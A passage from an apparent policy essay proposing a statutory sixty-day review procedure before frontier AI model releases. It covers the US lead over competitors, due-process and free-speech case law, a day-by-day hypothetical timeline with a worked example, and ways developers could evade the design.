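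A release pause would reduce that lead much less, because research would continue. It might even slow some competitors, since they can learn from a model once it is public. The developer would still lose sales and users, and a foreign company could win customers who would otherwise have waited for the American model.

Commentators disagree about how long the United States can safely pause AI development. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would probably require a deal with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible while it negotiates. Amodei wants to slow down without stopping, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the American lead leaves room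 for reasonable precautions.

That disagreement matters much less for a sixty-day hold on one model. Even by a cautious estimate, the United States could keep its lead through such a hold, provided another didn't immediately follow.

### Legal limits

A compulsory pause needs a statute. In April 1952, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he lacked the power, and several justices stressed that Congress had chosen other procedures for such disputes. A President who imposed a general waiting period on AI releases would face the same objection. An agency relying on an old statute would have to show that Congress had given it such a large power, which would be difficult if the statute dealt with another subject.

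Constitutional due process also limits what a statute can allow. The government can sometimes act first and hold a hearing afterward, but the hearing has to come soon. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness racing trainer for fifteen days after finding a drug in his horse. The Supreme Court held that the state could suspend him before a full hearing, but found the law unconstitutional as applied to him because it didn't guarantee a prompt hearing afterward.

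In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court accepted a wait of up to ninety days for a decision on a suspended bank official. The official had been formally charged with a crime, which gave the suspension independent support. An AI regulator acting on its own disputed tests should expect a court to allow less time.

Free speech protections could impose stricter limits. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before anyone could show them. The Supreme Court required the board to approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time. In court, the board had to prove its case, and the judge had to decide promptly.

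The *Freedman* requirements might not apply to an AI release. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court declined to impose them on permits for large park events because the city wasn't judging what anyone said there. A pause based on a model's ability to break into computers looks more like the park permits, while one based on the opinions in its answers looks more like film censorship. Congress could avoid much of the uncertainty by following the *Freedman* requirements anyway. They closely resemble the merger procedure, which already makes the government go to court.

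Short orders are difficult to challenge in court because courts normally drop a case once the dispute is over. They make an exception for disputes that always end too quickly for a court to decide and are likely to affect the same party again. A frontier developer could fairly argue that this exception applies, but a ruling months later wouldn't recover the lost sales. Setting a deadline for the court, and ending the order if the court misses it, would better protect the developer.

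### A hypothetical sixty-day procedure

The following hypothetical design assumes that Congress has set a limit on acceptable risk and chosen an official to apply it. A neutral board tests the model, a separate mediator runs the talks, and a permanent public advocate negotiates for the objectors. Testing and mediation happen at the same time, whereas most steps under the Railway Labor Act happen one after another.

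| Day | Step | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer gives notice and files the model's hash and its own test results. It may use the model only for safety testing. | The clock doesn't start until the filing is complete |
| By day 7 | The public advocate or a state governor may object, naming a specific danger and giving evidence | The developer may release on day 10 |
| 10 | The official accepts or rejects the objection | The objection goes ahead |
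| 10–30 | The board tests the model while the mediator meets both sides | The official decides without a report |
| 30 | The board publishes its findings and recommends conditions | As above |
| 40 | The official allows the release, sets conditions or blocks it | The developer may release on the board's conditions, or on its own last offer if there is no report |
| 60 | A block ends unless a court has upheld it | The developer may release |

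A court could uphold a block for up to ninety days. The official would need new findings and another court decision to extend it.

Suppose a developer files a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. On day 5 the advocate objects, because an outside researcher has got past its safeguards. The official accepts the objection on day 10. By day 20 the mediator has persuaded both sides to give hospitals and power companies early access and to monitor all use continuously. They still disagree about the public release, which the developer wants on day 40 and the advocate on day 130.

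On day 30, the board reports that the bypass works for two kinds of attack and gives attackers substantial help with one of them. The developer has written a repair that blocks 96 percent of attempts, but the testers have had only four days to test it. The developer now offers to wait until day 60, and the advocate shortens its request to day 90.

On day 40 the official gives hospitals and power companies immediate access and allows a public release on day 60 if the repair passes a longer test. The developer could sue, but a ruling would probably come too late to help it. The repair passes on day 55, and the developer releases the model on day 60. The advocate didn't get the later date, but the public model has a tested repair, and defenders had access twenty days before the public did.

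The emergency exception covers dangers that need immediate action. If someone finds a much worse bypass on day 70, when millions of people are using the model, the official can order the developer to switch off the dangerous function immediately, but must give written reasons within a day. The order lasts seven days, and a judge can extend it seven days at a time after reviewing the evidence, in private if necessary. The Fable 5 controls lasted eighteen days, so under this rule the government would have needed a judge to extend them twice.

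A second exception, borrowed from annawang's proposal, lets an auditor allow early use of the new model if another model is already causing damage and the new one could help stop it. The new model can then be used only for that purpose.

### Where the design could fail

Twenty days of testing may not be enough. annawang points out that some problems appear only when many AI agents work together, when a task takes a long time, or when a model has memory. Testing for these could take months. A longer testing period would help the testers, but it would delay every developer, including those whose models turned out to be safe.

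If the board is short of staff, the deadlines favor developers, as they would under OpenAI's plan. Letting the board suspend them would solve this, but would bring back the unlimited delay that makes mediation under the RLA so slow. Congress might allow one thirty-day extension and fund enough testers that it is rarely needed.

A developer might also try to avoid the procedure by dividing a large improvement into many small updates. annawang's proposal deals with this by comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait, so small gains together eventually require a new filing. Someone would still have to judge when the gains were large enough, and the developer would usually know more than anyone else about its latest version's capabilities.

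The limit on internal use is the hardest part to enforce. A hash can prove that the model a developer released is the one it filed, but not that the developer isn't using an unfiled copy for research. Evaluators inside the company might detect this if they could see how it was using its computers.

The official could be biased too. A government that wanted the model for its own use might approve it too easily, and one that disliked the developer might block it. The court would catch some unjustified blocks, but the current design lets nobody appeal an approval. Letting the advocate appeal would correct that but would add delay.

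The design also does not address PauseAI's objection that a short delay is useless if nobody knows how to fix the danger. If a ninety-day block expired before anyone found a fix, the official and the court would have to renew it, perhaps indefinitely, or let the developer release a model they still believed was unsafe.
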